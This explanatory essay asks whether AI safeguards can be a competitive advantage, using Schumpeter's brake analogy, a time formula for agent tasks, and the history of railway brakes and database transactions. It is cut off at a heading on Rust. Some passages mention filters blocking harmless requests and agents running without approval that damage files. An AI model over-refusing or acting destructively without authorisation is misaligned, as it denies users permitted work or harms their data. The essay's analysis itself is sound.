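# Can safety be a competitive advantage in AI products?

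## What does it mean to call safety a competitive advantage?

A firm has a competitive advantage when its product or way of working wins it customers who would otherwise go to a rival, or lets it keep more of what those customers pay. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) compete mainly on what their systems can do, how soon they release them and what they charge. Safety work can look like a disadvantage in that competition because testing delays releases, filters block some harmless requests along with the harmful ones, and requests for permission interrupt the user. Some people in and around the industry believe instead that good safeguards can win a firm customers, because they let customers work faster with a product or trust it with more.

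The usual illustration is the car brake. A brake slows the car, but drivers can go faster with one because they can stop in a short distance. The economist Joseph Schumpeter used the image in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942), in a chapter called "Monopolistic Practices". He wrote that a claim of his was no more paradoxical than saying that "motorcars are traveling faster than they otherwise would because they are provided with brakes" (p. 88, Harper edition). He was defending firms that hold up prices, restrict output and keep competitors at bay, and was not writing about safety devices.

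Schumpeter argued that investors need protection when they build a plant in a market that new products and techniques may overturn at any moment. Most economists accept patents, temporary secrecy and long contracts signed in advance as normal forms of protection. Where a firm cannot get a patent or a contract, he thought it could protect its investment by charging a high price that pays off the plant quickly, or by keeping spare capacity to fight competitors. He compared this with insurance. Nobody objects when a firm passes on the cost of war insurance to its buyers, but if no insurer will take the risk, a price that covers it looks like profiteering. In his view, an observer who studies a single moment sees only the restriction and misses the long-term expansion it protects.

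Three pages later he conceded that many restrictive practices do harm output in the long run, and that an all-pervading cartel system might conceivably sabotage all progress. The net effect, he wrote, depends on the circumstances of each case. This qualification matters as much as the image of brakes for anyone who borrows it. Restraining each single move can speed up the whole only if people would otherwise have held back. Brakes don't make a driver faster if he is reckless enough to drive flat out without them, unless he would otherwise have crashed.

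Writers on AI now often borrow the analogy of a racing car's brakes. Techweek's *Why AI Needs More Than a Green Light* quotes Luana Lo Piccolo, a legal strategist, who told a 2025 conference that AI resembles Formula One, where even the fastest car cannot compete without precise brakes. flyingpenguin's blog post *No Brakes, No Speed* goes further, arguing that a compulsory inspection would make a racing car faster to produce as well as to drive, and so no AI system should act on its own without a renewable certificate from an independent inspector. Both arguments are about governance. Whether they also hold for a product that customers can decline to buy is a separate question, and asking it precisely requires some vocabulary.

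### The terms, with one job as the example

Suppose that a company wants to merge the duplicate entries in its customer database and gives the work to an AI system.

An **agent** is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database. For example, an agent might search a set of records, then write and run a small program to find duplicates, unlike a chatbot that only explains how to do this.

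A **safeguard** is any feature of a product or its surroundings that makes harm less likely or less severe. For example, a database backup made before an AI agent starts is a safeguard, even though it doesn't change the agent.

**Usable speed** is how fast work gets done, including the time for waiting, checking, failures and repairs, which top speed leaves out. If the agent merges the records in ten minutes and an employee then spends two hours checking the result, the job has taken 130 minutes.

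**Isolation**, often called sandboxing, means running a program where it can reach only chosen files, networks and accounts. For example, the agent might work on a copy of the customer records, on a machine with no internet connection.

A **transaction** is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. If the agent's program crashes after merging 300 of 900 duplicates, a database that treats the merge as one transaction returns to its state before the merge, so nobody has to sort out a half-merged list.

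The **alignment tax** is the extra cost or lost performance that results from making an AI system behave as intended. For example, if training a model to request confirmation before deleting records makes it write worse programs, that decline is the tax. The tax is negative if the training makes the model more useful, which some researchers argue happens.

Any claim about speed also needs a **baseline**, the product or way of working to which the safeguarded product is compared. An isolated agent may well beat an agent that stops for a person's approval before every command, but it may lose to a product without the safeguard, which is usually easier to install. An improvement measured against the heavily supervised agent doesn't show how the isolated agent compares with the unguarded product, which the customer may be considering instead.

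### Four ways in which safety could pay

The brake argument is that a safeguard speeds up the user's work if it reduces the total time spent watching an agent, approving its steps and repairing its mistakes. The customer can notice this benefit on every job, even when there is no accident to prevent.

Safety can also allow a product to be permitted or released at all. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, says that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If a company would otherwise have withheld its model, the safeguards allowed it to earn money from the model, but they gave it no advantage over a rival willing to release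 without them. Law can remove that option for rivals by holding every company to the same condition. Gilad Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that clear rules can even speed up development, since uncertainty about liability paralyses firms, though his subject is how states should regulate AI and he does not compare products.

A good safety record might also win over customers who hesitate to use AI, since misuse and malfunctions "can erode trust and impede adoption", as Bengio and colleagues put it. Cars offer a rough precedent. American road deaths more than tripled between 1915 and 1925. According to Imbue's *common good*, an essay on an AI company's blog, manufacturers' work on safety took off only in the 1930s, when they realised that they could use features such as hydraulic brakes to set their cars apart. Seat belts and padded dashboards became part of the federal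 standard only in the 1960s, so the market did not bring in every useful safeguard at the same pace. One company's safety record may also affect sales at others. An accident at one AI company may frighten customers away from all of them, and a careful company may reassure people who then buy from someone else.

Finally, a safeguard can lower the cost of failures, such as lost data, refunds, lawsuits and a damaged reputation. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, filed for a stock-market listing in October 2026, it acknowledged that failing to manage safety risks could hurt its brand and results, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. It also said it could face lawsuits over harm from its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. This is weak evidence of how large the costs are, since companies that go public routinely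 list every risk they can identify. Preventing a failure saves a firm money only if the firm would otherwise have had to pay for it, and the law on who must pay is unsettled. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across developers, application makers and users.

People sometimes use the phrase in two other senses, neither of which requires a safer product. The technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, uses it to mean that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives the company licence to pursue its business aggressively. The other sense is protection from competitors. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of Open Markets Institute Europe accepts that many AI companies hold their views on safety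 sincerely, but points out that OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper competitors. These include models that anyone may download and run on their own machines. A safety rule that these competitors struggled to meet would help the established firms even if their own products were no safer. This second sense is the closest to what Schumpeter was defending.

### Three claims that often run together

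Someone who calls safety a competitive advantage may mean that a safeguard raises usable speed, that the product with the safeguard gains market share, or that the world ends up safer. It is easy to infer each claim from the one before it, because each makes the next more plausible. An invented example shows how one can be true while another is false.

Suppose two firms sell agents that pay a company's invoices. The guarded agent can pay only suppliers on an approved list. It takes 30 minutes to process a batch, and a bookkeeper needs ten more to check it. The unguarded agent takes 20 minutes, after which the bookkeeper spends an hour finding and reversing wrong payments. The guarded agent therefore has the higher usable speed, at 40 minutes per batch against 80. But buyers judge the agents in a short demonstration, where they see only 30 minutes against 20, and the guarded agent also takes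 a day to set up. Most buyers choose the unguarded agent, so the safeguard raises usable speed without winning market share.

Suppose the seller now shortens the set-up, explains the arithmetic to buyers and takes most of the market. A customer that used to give an agent 1,000 batches a year now gives it 10,000 and stops checking its work. Even if wrong payments fall from four per thousand batches to two, the agent's total rises from four a year to 20, and some of the loss falls on suppliers who never chose either product. The seller has gained market share while agents do more damage than before. Whether the world is less safe again depends on the baseline. If the clerks who used to handle the other 9,000 batches made more mistakes on them than the agent does, the combined total of wrong payments has fallen.

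A safeguard can also protect strangers while it slows down the customer and sends some business elsewhere. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has listed very aggressive filtering for biological risks and the delay of a model called Mythos among the company's safety measures. Zvi Mowshowitz, a frequent critic of the company, agrees in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the measures on Amodei's list came at substantial cost to it. If the filtering works, it protects the possible victims of an attack, and hardly any of them will have chosen Claude for that reason.

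Each claim therefore needs its own kind of evidence. Testing the claim about usable speed requires timing whole jobs, including repairs, with and without the safeguard. The claim about market share requires evidence of what buyers chose when they had a real choice and the products were otherwise alike. The claim about the world requires counting harm to everyone, including people who neither buy nor sell the product, and accounting for any extra use the safeguard encourages. A good result on the timing test doesn't establish either of the other claims.

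### The case that safety is a handicap

Bengio and colleagues state the opposing view, that firms investing heavily in reducing risk "may face competitive disadvantages relative to those that prioritise development speed". Their example is a developer that holds a model back for more testing and so risks losing market share to less cautious competitors. They present this as a possibility and do not estimate the size of the loss.

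They treat this as one of several market failures. Private companies have less reason to spend money preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. Many of the possible harms from AI also fall on third parties. When somebody uses an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent, the victim is harmed, but the user and the company that sold the system may not be. Even a free, instant and perfectly reliable safeguard against such use could still attract no customers, because it protects people other than the buyers.

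*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that, according to industry insiders, the race for supremacy in AI may be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety. On thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own initiative but will slow development only if the whole industry does. The company also claims that it will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in having AI systems build their successors. If Anthropic expected caution alone to win customers, it would have less need to wait for the others. But a prospectus is written for investors, and Anthropic has reasons to sound competitive in it.

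None of this directly contradicts the brake argument, because the two concern different speeds. Bengio and colleagues mean how fast a developer releases models, whereas the brake argument is about how fast a customer gets work done. A developer can lose three months to testing and then sell a product that lets its customers finish sooner. Whether the delay or the faster work has more effect on sales depends on how the firms compete, especially on how long a lead lasts. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine per cent to two in thirteen months, and he concludes that giving up safety for a temporary lead makes no sense. That may be right for a government. But if rivals catch up within months, a company that spends a few months on extra testing can lose most of the time in which its model would have been the best on sale.

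## How can a safeguard make a product faster?

Simple mechanics shows how much extra speed a driver gets from better brakes. Imagine a driver who can see 100 metres ahead and wants to be able to stop within that distance. While the driver reacts, the car carries on at full speed. If v is the speed and t the reaction time, it covers vt metres before the brakes bite. It then slows at a steady rate a, which takes another v²/2a metres. At the highest speed that still allows a stop in time, the two distances add up to the sight distance d:

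vt + v²/2a = d

Solving for v gives

v = −at + √(a²t² + 2ad)

A driver who reacts in one second and brakes at 4 metres per second squared (m/s²) can drive at about 88 km/h and still stop within 100 metres. With brakes twice as strong, at 8 m/s², the same driver can do about 118 km/h, which is a third faster. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so even a driver who reacted instantly would gain only 41 per cent. With a one-second reaction, the gain is smaller because stronger brakes don't shorten the distance the car covers before the driver brakes.

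Slow reactions shrink the gain further. A driver who needs 2.5 seconds to react can do 72 km/h with the weaker brakes and 89 km/h with the stronger ones, a gain of 24 per cent. Even the higher speed is hardly faster than the quick driver can go with the weak brakes. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed*, a wiki page about threats to humanity's survival, points out that even perfect brakes are not enough for a driver who has no time to react. Likewise, even a perfect stop button is not enough for a user whose agent can delete a thousand files in a second.

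These values are realistic. Road engineers use the same equation in reverse to calculate how far ahead drivers must be able to see on a road designed for a given speed. The Texas Department of Transportation's *4.11 Sight Distance* sets the reaction time at 2.5 seconds, and the Federal Highway Administration's *Elements of Design* sets the braking rate at 3.4 m/s². Both figures are cautious. *Speed and Sight Criteria for Geometric Design* (Savolainen, Donnell and Rosenow, 2025) reports that drivers in real crashes and near-crashes took 1.3 seconds on average to react and braked at about 6.7 m/s².

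### From the road to an agent's task

Someone who gives a job to an AI agent faces a similar limit. If a mistake would take hours to put right, it makes sense to stop the agent often and look at what it is about to do. If the user can undo a mistake in minutes, the agent can run for longer between checks. The expected time for a whole job is

total time = work + (approvals × wait) + safeguard overhead + (chance of failure × repair time)

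Sums of this kind are common in computing. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) calculates the total time a long computation takes as its running time without faults, plus the number of faults times the average time lost to each.

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, applies a similar formula to office work. It adds up the model's own time, an expert's time to review the result, and the chance that the result is not good enough multiplied by the time the expert needs to do the job by hand. Experts took 404 minutes per task on average, and GPT-5 produced a result about 90 times faster. But reviewing a result took 109 minutes, and experts preferred the model's version to a human's only 39 per cent of the time. With review and rework included, using the model is only 1.12 times as fast as working alone.

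GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, and a better one would need less rework, but review time would still limit the speedup. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, points out that on these figures even a perfect, instantaneous model could make the expert at most 3.7 times as fast if the expert still spends 109 minutes reviewing every result. As models improve, a larger share of the remaining delay comes from checking, so a safeguard that makes checking shorter or less frequent becomes more valuable.

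### The four terms

*Work* is the time the agent spends reading, writing and running programs. Most safeguards hardly change it. Isolation can lengthen it when the agent can't reach a file or website it needs and has to find another way.

*Approvals × wait* is the total time a job is paused while the agent waits for a person to approve its next action. Isolation can reduce this time by making some requests unnecessary, since an agent working on a copy can do little harm to the original. The average wait depends heavily on the few requests made while the user is away. According to *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), four of the five harnesses tested (the programs that connect a model to its tools) wait indefinitely for an answer. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents, found a median wait for human input of 1.4 minutes, but one wait in ten lasted more than 20 minutes. These waits include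 time users spent deciding what to ask for next, so approvals alone may be quicker.

*From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) reports that, across 35,037 coding sessions, the model and its tools were running for a median of 20 per cent of the time a session was open. Much of the remaining time has nothing to do with safety, since people leave sessions open overnight. A safeguard could recover only the part they spend on approvals.

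*Safeguard overhead* is the time a safeguard adds to every job, even when nothing goes wrong. It includes the time spent setting up an isolated workspace and saving copies of the system's state. More frequent copies take more time but leave less work to redo after a failure. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives Young's formula, a standard rule for balancing the two. The best interval between saves is roughly the square root of twice the product of the time a save takes and the average time between failures.

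Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) applies the rule to a cluster of 504 processors that was training a large language model. Runs broke down about every 56 hours. In the main phase, each save took about 18 seconds and the operators saved every 133.5 minutes, so saving used 0.22 per cent of the time. Each breakdown destroyed almost an hour of training on average. Saving about every 45 minutes, as Young's formula recommends, would have tripled the time spent saving but cut the estimated total loss from 2.2 to about 1.3 per cent.

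Training is an unusually favourable case for the brake argument. Without saved copies, every breakdown would send a run back to its start, and a run that needs several weeks would almost never finish. Customers would have little reason to buy a product without this safeguard, however fast it was between breakdowns. The argument is weaker for an agent's half-hour job, because most such jobs finish without a failure even if nobody has taken precautions.

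The average time lost to failure per job is *chance of failure × repair time*. Tests and better models lower the chance of failure. Rollback, which returns a system to its state before a change, shortens the repair time. Repair time includes the time before anyone notices the failure, which is like the driver's reaction time. In Lablup's records, people sometimes restarted a broken run at once and sometimes took more than seven hours.

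Isolation and rollback let a user restore a deleted file quickly, but they help less when an agent's work is merely wrong, because the user must find the error before deciding to undo it. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports on a survey that asked engineers how they had lost time when using coding agents. Of 67 substantive answers, 49 per cent described wrong or poor output, some of it plausible at first sight. Another 18 per cent mentioned the effort of verifying output, which sometimes took more time than the agent had saved.

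### An invented example

In this invented example, an agent needs 30 minutes of work for each job, and 4 per cent of jobs go wrong. In the first setup, a person approves 25 steps at half a minute each, and a failure takes 120 minutes to repair. In the second, the agent runs in isolation with rollback, which adds three minutes per job but reduces the approvals to four and the repair time to ten minutes. In the third, the agent has no safeguards and asks for no approvals.

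| Way of working | Work | Approvals | Overhead | Average repair | Total (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step approval | 30 | 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 | 0 | 4% × 120 = 4.8 | 47.3 |
| Isolation and rollback | 30 | 4 × 0.5 = 2 | 3 | 4% × 10 = 0.4 | 35.4 |
| No safeguard | 30 | 0 | 0 | 4% × 120 = 4.8 | 34.8 |

Compared with step-by-step approval, isolation and rollback save almost 12 minutes, a quarter of the total. Most of the saving comes from removing 21 approvals, so the isolated agent would be faster even if neither agent ever failed. A seller could truthfully advertise isolation and rollback as a safeguard that makes work faster.

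The unguarded agent is still 36 seconds faster on average. The isolated agent adds 5.4 minutes to the basic 30, while the unguarded agent adds an average of 4 per cent of the time it takes to repair a failure. The safeguard therefore saves time when a repair takes more than 5.4 ÷ 0.04 = 135 minutes. If repairs stay at 120 minutes, the isolated agent is faster on average once more than about 4.5 per cent of jobs fail.

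Customers can't easily see an average like this. In 96 jobs out of 100, the unguarded agent finishes in 30 minutes and the isolated one in 35. In the other four, the unguarded agent takes 150 minutes and the isolated one takes 45. A customer who tries the unguarded agent on ten jobs has about a two-in-three chance of seeing no failure and naturally concluding that it is the faster product.

Whether a safeguard saves time can also depend on how time is measured. The totals above are elapsed time, which matters to someone waiting for the result. If the user does other work while the agent runs, the time the user spends on the job is a better measure. Counting only approvals and repairs, that is 17.3 minutes with step-by-step approval, 4.8 with no safeguard and 2.4 with isolation, provided the computer handles the three minutes of overhead by itself. The isolated agent takes the least of the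 user's time, although it finishes slightly later than the unguarded one.

### Replacing a check or adding one

A safeguard raises usable speed most easily when it replaces a slower check. A customer who used to approve every step avoids 21 approvals by switching to isolation. A customer who let the agent run freely had no approvals to avoid, so the same product adds five minutes to every job and has to save that time on repairs. Whether a safeguard slows a customer down therefore depends on how that customer worked before.

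A safeguard may also fail to replace the check it was meant to replace. If the seller adds isolation and rollback but the agent still asks for all 25 approvals, the job takes 45.9 minutes, and nearly all of the gain is lost. With isolation and no approvals, the job takes 33.4 minutes, and the guarded agent is faster than the unguarded one. So in this example isolation and rollback save more time than they take, and the four remaining approvals make the guarded agent slower than the unguarded one. Those approvals may still be worth keeping if they cover actions that rollback can't reverse. How many approvals isolation removes in real products, and how much time rollback saves, would have to be measured.

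Both baselines exist in practice, sometimes in the same product. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 80 that involved automatic approval. Some users turn on a "YOLO mode", which lets the agent do anything without asking, because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. The reports show that some customers already use an agent with no approvals, but because they cover things that went wrong, they can't show how common the mode is or how often it works well.

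Developers say they would accept other safeguards in place of approvals. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents and asked what would persuade them to give an agent more autonomy. More than half of the responses were requests for firm limits on the agent or for ways to observe or reverse its actions. But by their own account, developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to let more actions through without careful review, and there was no sign that they used more safeguards to compensate. It seems that at least some users drop the slow check without replacing it.

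### What the formula leaves out

The example gives all three agents the same chance of failure, which understates the benefit of approvals if they catch mistakes. Suppose that only 4 per cent of jobs fail because of approvals. Step-by-step approval would then be faster than having no safeguard if more than about 14 per cent of jobs failed without approvals, which means that approvals would have to prevent about 70 per cent of failures. Approval would still be slower than isolation in this example, because even if every isolated job failed, a ten-minute repair would keep the total at 45 minutes. This assumes that rollback limits the damage to ten minutes each time.

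People probably do not catch that many mistakes. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64 per cent of developers said that they often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Among those who carefully reviewed the agent's finished code, the figure was still 61 per cent. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to do this than those who did not (70 per cent against 43). The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, and the survey did not measure how many harmful actions they let through.

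*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) uses records of behaviour instead, covering 400 people's 11,429 reviews of agent-written code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22 per cent fewer comments, but their reviews took 3.5 times as long to arrive. The paper attributes this to growing workloads, which lead reviewers to approve by reflex. Some reviewers may also have learnt which agents deserve trust, and reviewing finished code is a different task from approving an action. Still, if the paper's explanation is right, a human check can become both slower and less useful, which makes it a good candidate for replacement.

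The sum also leaves out failures that nobody notices. A user who skips the final check records a shorter time, and someone else finds the mistake later. For such cases, Lijo proposes a break-even figure, calculated by dividing the time saved per job by the extra share of jobs that go out with an error. The threshold of 135 minutes follows the same logic. He applies the formula to an experiment in which consultants worked on a problem chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Without AI, they took 37.7 minutes and 84.5 per cent of them were right. With GPT-4 and some advice on prompting, they took 26.2 minutes and 60 per cent were right. The tool was worth using only if a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes to find and correct.

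Trust can produce the same result. In his own experiment, Lijo had one AI model check financial briefs drafted by another and gave it an error rate for the drafts. When the true rate was 30 per cent but the reviewing model was told 3 per cent, it looked up far fewer figures, and a wrong one reached the client in 22.5 per cent of briefs instead of none. The experiment did not test people, but if a safeguard makes users trust an agent more than is warranted, the chance of failure in the formula may rise after they buy the agent, an effect known as risk compensation.

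Rare, very large losses are a different problem because hardly any customer could discover them by trying the product. Suppose that one job in 10,000 destroys records that take 50,000 minutes of staff time to rebuild. That adds five minutes to the average job, enough to put the unguarded agent well behind an isolated one that prevents the loss. By a statistical rule that Lijo cites, a customer would have to run about 30,000 jobs without such a loss to show with 95 per cent confidence that it happens less than once in 10,000 jobs. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate of time saved doesn't capture the cost of catastrophic mistakes. Experts who graded the tasks that GPT-5 had lost to a human marked roughly 3 per cent as catastrophic. An average is also a poor guide for a small firm that couldn't survive one such loss.

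Some failures include an irreversible effect, such as a sent email. If half of the failures in the invented example were irreversible and lost as much time with rollback as without it, the break-even point would rise from 135 to 260 minutes lost per failure. In that case, a safeguard that stops the email before it leaves would be worth more than a faster way of restoring files.

Finally, the formula counts only the customer's minutes. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, 55 per cent of the 299 people who answered one question said they handled material from colleagues that they suspected was AI-generated. Handling it took them an average of 1.6 hours a week. An employer may eventually notice that time, because it pays both the sender and the recipient. The customer's total may never include harm to third parties, such as a stranger whose medical records an agent leaks, so the formula counts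 a safeguard that prevents such harm only as overhead.

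## What happened when trains, databases and system software were made safer?

Railway companies faced the driver's problem from the previous section on a much larger scale. In the 1860s nobody could brake a whole train at once. Linda Hall Library's *Evolution of Couplers and Brakes on 19th Century Railroads* describes how each car had its own brake, which a brakeman worked by turning a handwheel at the end of the car. A driver who saw danger had to whistle to the brakemen, and the train kept moving while they responded.

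Adams (1879), in *The Battle of the Brakes*, reports that in a British Royal Commission's trials at Newark, hand-braked trains travelling at an average of 47 miles per hour took 1,120 yards to stop. The Commission also tested eight newer brakes, each on a train of thirteen cars and a locomotive. The automatic air brake invented by the American George Westinghouse clearly performed best. Based on its results, the Commission concluded that a train should be able to stop within 275 yards from 50 miles per hour, equivalent to about 250 yards from 47.

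Braking distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so a hand-braked train could stop within the same 250 yards only if it was going about 22 miles per hour or slower. The better brake let a driver go more than twice as fast and stop in that distance. But trains did not become twice as fast, because drivers had already been running fast without good brakes. As early as 1830, a locomotive averaged about 41 miles per hour over 17 miles. For passenger trains, the air brake mainly made existing speeds less dangerous.

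### How the air brake fails safe

Westinghouse patented his first air brake in 1869. A pump on the locomotive sent compressed air through a pipe to a cylinder on each car, and the pressure pushed the brake blocks against the wheels. If the train broke in two, the air escaped and the brakes stopped working.

He then reversed the arrangement. Usselman (1984) explains in *Air Brakes for Freight Trains* that in the automatic brake, compressed air in the pipe keeps the brakes off while the train is moving. To stop, the driver lets air out of the pipe. When the pressure falls, a triple valve on each car lets compressed air from the car's own reservoir into the brake cylinder. A broken coupling also empties the pipe, so both parts of the train brake without anyone touching a control. Engineers call a design like this fail-safe because it goes to its safe state when something breaks.

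Many British railways nevertheless preferred Smith's vacuum brake, which did not apply itself in an accident and was made of less durable materials, but was easy to understand and cheap to buy. Adams reports that by 1879 British railways were using it almost exactly twice as much as Westinghouse's. Some buyers also had interests of their own. The London and North Western Railway's locomotive superintendent helped invent an emergency brake that the company put on 2,052 carriages, even though the brake failed to meet the government's published requirements.

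Adams, who strongly favoured the Westinghouse brake, thought non-automatic brakes were dangerous because ninety-nine successes in a hundred would give crews a "fatal confidence" in them. He predicted that a catastrophe would end their use. In June 1889, near Armagh in Ireland, a crew divided a passenger train that had stalled on a hill. Its non-automatic vacuum brakes stopped working on the rear carriages when the crew uncoupled them. The carriages ran back down the hill into another train, and about 80 people died. Parliament made automatic brakes compulsory on passenger trains later that year.

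### Why freight trains waited

Almost all American passenger lines had adopted air brakes by 1877, according to Usselman. The earliest reliable national statistics, for 1889, show that railroads had automatic air brakes on 23,540 of their 25,665 passenger cars, but the same railroads had them on less than 8 per cent of their roughly one million freight cars.

Mixed ownership of freight cars explains much of the delay. A car often travelled across the country behind the locomotives of several companies. Air brakes need an unbroken pipe from the locomotive, so one car without a pipe disables the brakes on every car behind it. If a company fitted air brakes to its own cars, other railways would haul many of those cars in trains that could not use the brakes, while the company itself hauled other railways' cars that had none. Usselman argues that most railways equipped their freight trains only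 after they had developed ways to coordinate technical changes across the industry.

Some western railways fitted air brakes to their freight cars earlier. Shared owners made it easier for these railways to act together, and their mountain routes made good brakes more valuable. According to a research note from Stanford University, between 75 and 80 per cent of the Northern Pacific's freight cars had air brakes by 1891. The value of the cargo mattered too. The Pennsylvania Railroad bought air brakes for its livestock cars.

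The early brake also worked badly on long trains. Air left the pipe only at the front, so the front cars began to brake well before the rear ones, which ran into them. Managers at several railways wrote to one another about the shocks, and trials at Burlington, Iowa, in 1886 and 1887 made the problem public. Westinghouse solved it in 1887 with a wider pipe and a new triple valve. In an emergency stop, a pressure wave now travelled down the train almost at once, and the valve on each car let air straight from the pipe into the brake cylinder. Before this, a freight company had a practical reason to wait, because the brake did not yet work properly on long trains.

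It was also unclear how much money faster freight trains would save. Usselman cites the economic historian Albert Fishlow, who calculated that air brakes raised productivity much less than other innovations such as steel rails, and suggested that the railways were rational to wait. A freight car spent most of its time standing in yards or being loaded, so running faster between stops hardly shortened its whole journey. Usselman accepts that Fishlow may be right in hindsight, but says managers at the time did not fully understand what the brakes would save.

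Most of the benefit of safer trains went to people who did not decide whether to buy the safety equipment. Brakemen rode on the freight cars to work the hand brakes, and many died when they fell off or hit something overhead. Aldrich, in *History of Workplace Safety in the United States, 1880-1970*, reports that around 1900 only about half of fatal accidents at work led to any compensation, and that the average payment was about half a year's wages. Williams-Searle (1999), in *Courting Risk*, describes how the Illinois Central Railroad paid $500 to settle a $12,000 claim over the death of a brakeman, Albinus Roy. He concludes that railways found it cheaper to invest in new workers than in safety equipment.

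Brakemen therefore turned to politics, and more than 10,000 of them signed a petition for safety legislation in 1889. Iowa passed a law in 1890, and the federal Safety Appliance Act followed in 1893. It required interstate trains to have enough cars with power brakes for the driver to control the train's speed without brakemen, and it required cars to couple without a worker standing between them. After an extension, the railways had until 1900 to comply. Aldrich notes that they had begun to install the equipment in 1888, once it worked on long trains, and that it was expected to raise productivity as well as safety. The Act sped up this change and gave each company better reason to expect that neighbouring railways' cars would have brakes too.

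The equipment saved lives. Aldrich's figures show that between 1889 and 1901, deaths of American trainmen from falls and overhead obstructions dropped from 3.25 to 2.03 per thousand a year, and deaths from coupling cars dropped from 1.73 to 0.78. But the death rate from all causes dropped only from 8.52 to 7.35, because deaths from other causes rose from 3.54 to 4.54. The figures do not show why, though heavier traffic or longer trains could have contributed.

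### Databases that dropped transactions and brought them back

To move £100 from Ann's bank account to Ben's, a program subtracts £100 from one record and adds it to another. If the computer crashes between the two steps, the money disappears. A database that treats the steps as one transaction writes them to a log, which it uses after a crash to complete or undo the transfer. It also locks both records during the transfer. Without locks, two withdrawals of £80 could each read Ann's balance of £100 at the same moment, and the bank would approve both.

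Both protections slow the database down. In *OLTP Through the Looking Glass* (2008), Harizopoulos, Abadi and colleagues measured the overhead by removing one part after another from Shore, a research database, until it did little more than read and change records in memory. The original handled about 640 transactions a second and the stripped version about 12,700, roughly 20 times as many.

Transactions account for only part of that factor. Logging took about 12 per cent of the instructions and locking about 16 per cent. Managing in-memory copies of data stored on disk took the largest share, about 35 per cent. Removing only the log and the locks would have cut the instructions by 28 per cent, which would make the database about 1.4 times as fast if every instruction took the same time. The breakdown does not include the time transactions spend waiting for each other's locks, which can be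 considerable in a busy system.

Transactions are slower when the records are on different machines. Each machine has to confirm that it can make the change before any of them makes it final, and if one fails at the wrong moment, the others may have to wait with their records locked. For a company whose website must always respond, that wait can be worse than an occasional inconsistency.

Amazon's engineers took this view when they built Dynamo, a store for data such as shopping carts. DeCandia, Hastorun and colleagues (2007) wrote in *Dynamo* that, in Amazon's experience, databases with full transactional guarantees tended to have poor availability. Dynamo changes one item at a time and accepts a change even when some of its machines cannot reach the others. This can leave two versions of a customer's cart, which the shop later merges. The merge keeps everything the customer added, but deleted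 items may reappear. In one 24-hour period, 99.94 per cent of requests found only one version.

This tradeoff makes sense for a shopping cart, because a deleted book that reappears only slightly annoys the customer, while a cart that won't accept new items loses a sale. A bank could hardly treat account balances the same way.

MongoDB, a popular database released in 2009, made a similar trade for general use. It could change a single document (a record that may hold many related facts) all at once, but not several documents together. Many applications could avoid the problem by keeping related facts in one document. Until late 2012, the standard software for connecting to MongoDB did not wait by default for confirmation that the database had accepted a change. Programmers could start quickly and get fast responses. The missing safeguard did not stop the business from growing, and the company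 went public in October 2017 without offering transactions across several documents. It added them in 2018 and extended them in 2019 to data spread over many machines. In 2018, Amazon also added transactions to DynamoDB, a later database that it sells to other companies.

Google had reversed course earlier. Its Bigtable system could change only one row at a time, and *Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) reports frequent complaints about this from Google's programmers. At least 300 Google applications used another system, Megastore, despite its relatively low performance, partly because its data was simpler to manage. Spanner offered transactions across data centres. Its designers argued that programmers should use transactions freely and deal with slowness where it arises, instead of always writing code to work around the lack of transactions.

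When Google's advertising system ran on Spanner, an average read took about 9 milliseconds. Making a change final took about 72 milliseconds at one site and 103 across several. *F1* (Shute, Vingralek and colleagues, 2013) explains that the advertising team offset these delays by redesigning its programs to make fewer, larger requests, so users waited about as long as they had with the old system. The paper also reports that developers using databases with weaker guarantees spent a significant part of their time building complex, error-prone ways to cope with out-of-date data.

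The argument about brakes also applies to programmers, who work faster with transactions because they no longer have to write and check their own protection against half-finished changes. The delay that transactions add is measured in milliseconds, but the evidence for the time they save is the judgement of engineers, reported in the Spanner and F1 papers. Those engineers had used systems with and without transactions at a very large scale, but they also built the replacements. Neither paper times programmers doing the same job with each kind of system.

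Other evidence suggests that programmers struggle to provide such protection themselves. *ACIDRain* (Warszawski and Bailis, 2017) examined 12 widely used programs for running online shops and found 22 weaknesses that an attacker could exploit by sending several requests at once, for example to spend a gift card more than once. The databases behind these shops offered transactions, but either the programmers had failed to use them where needed, or the databases ran by default with weaker protection than the programs required.

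### Rust in Android

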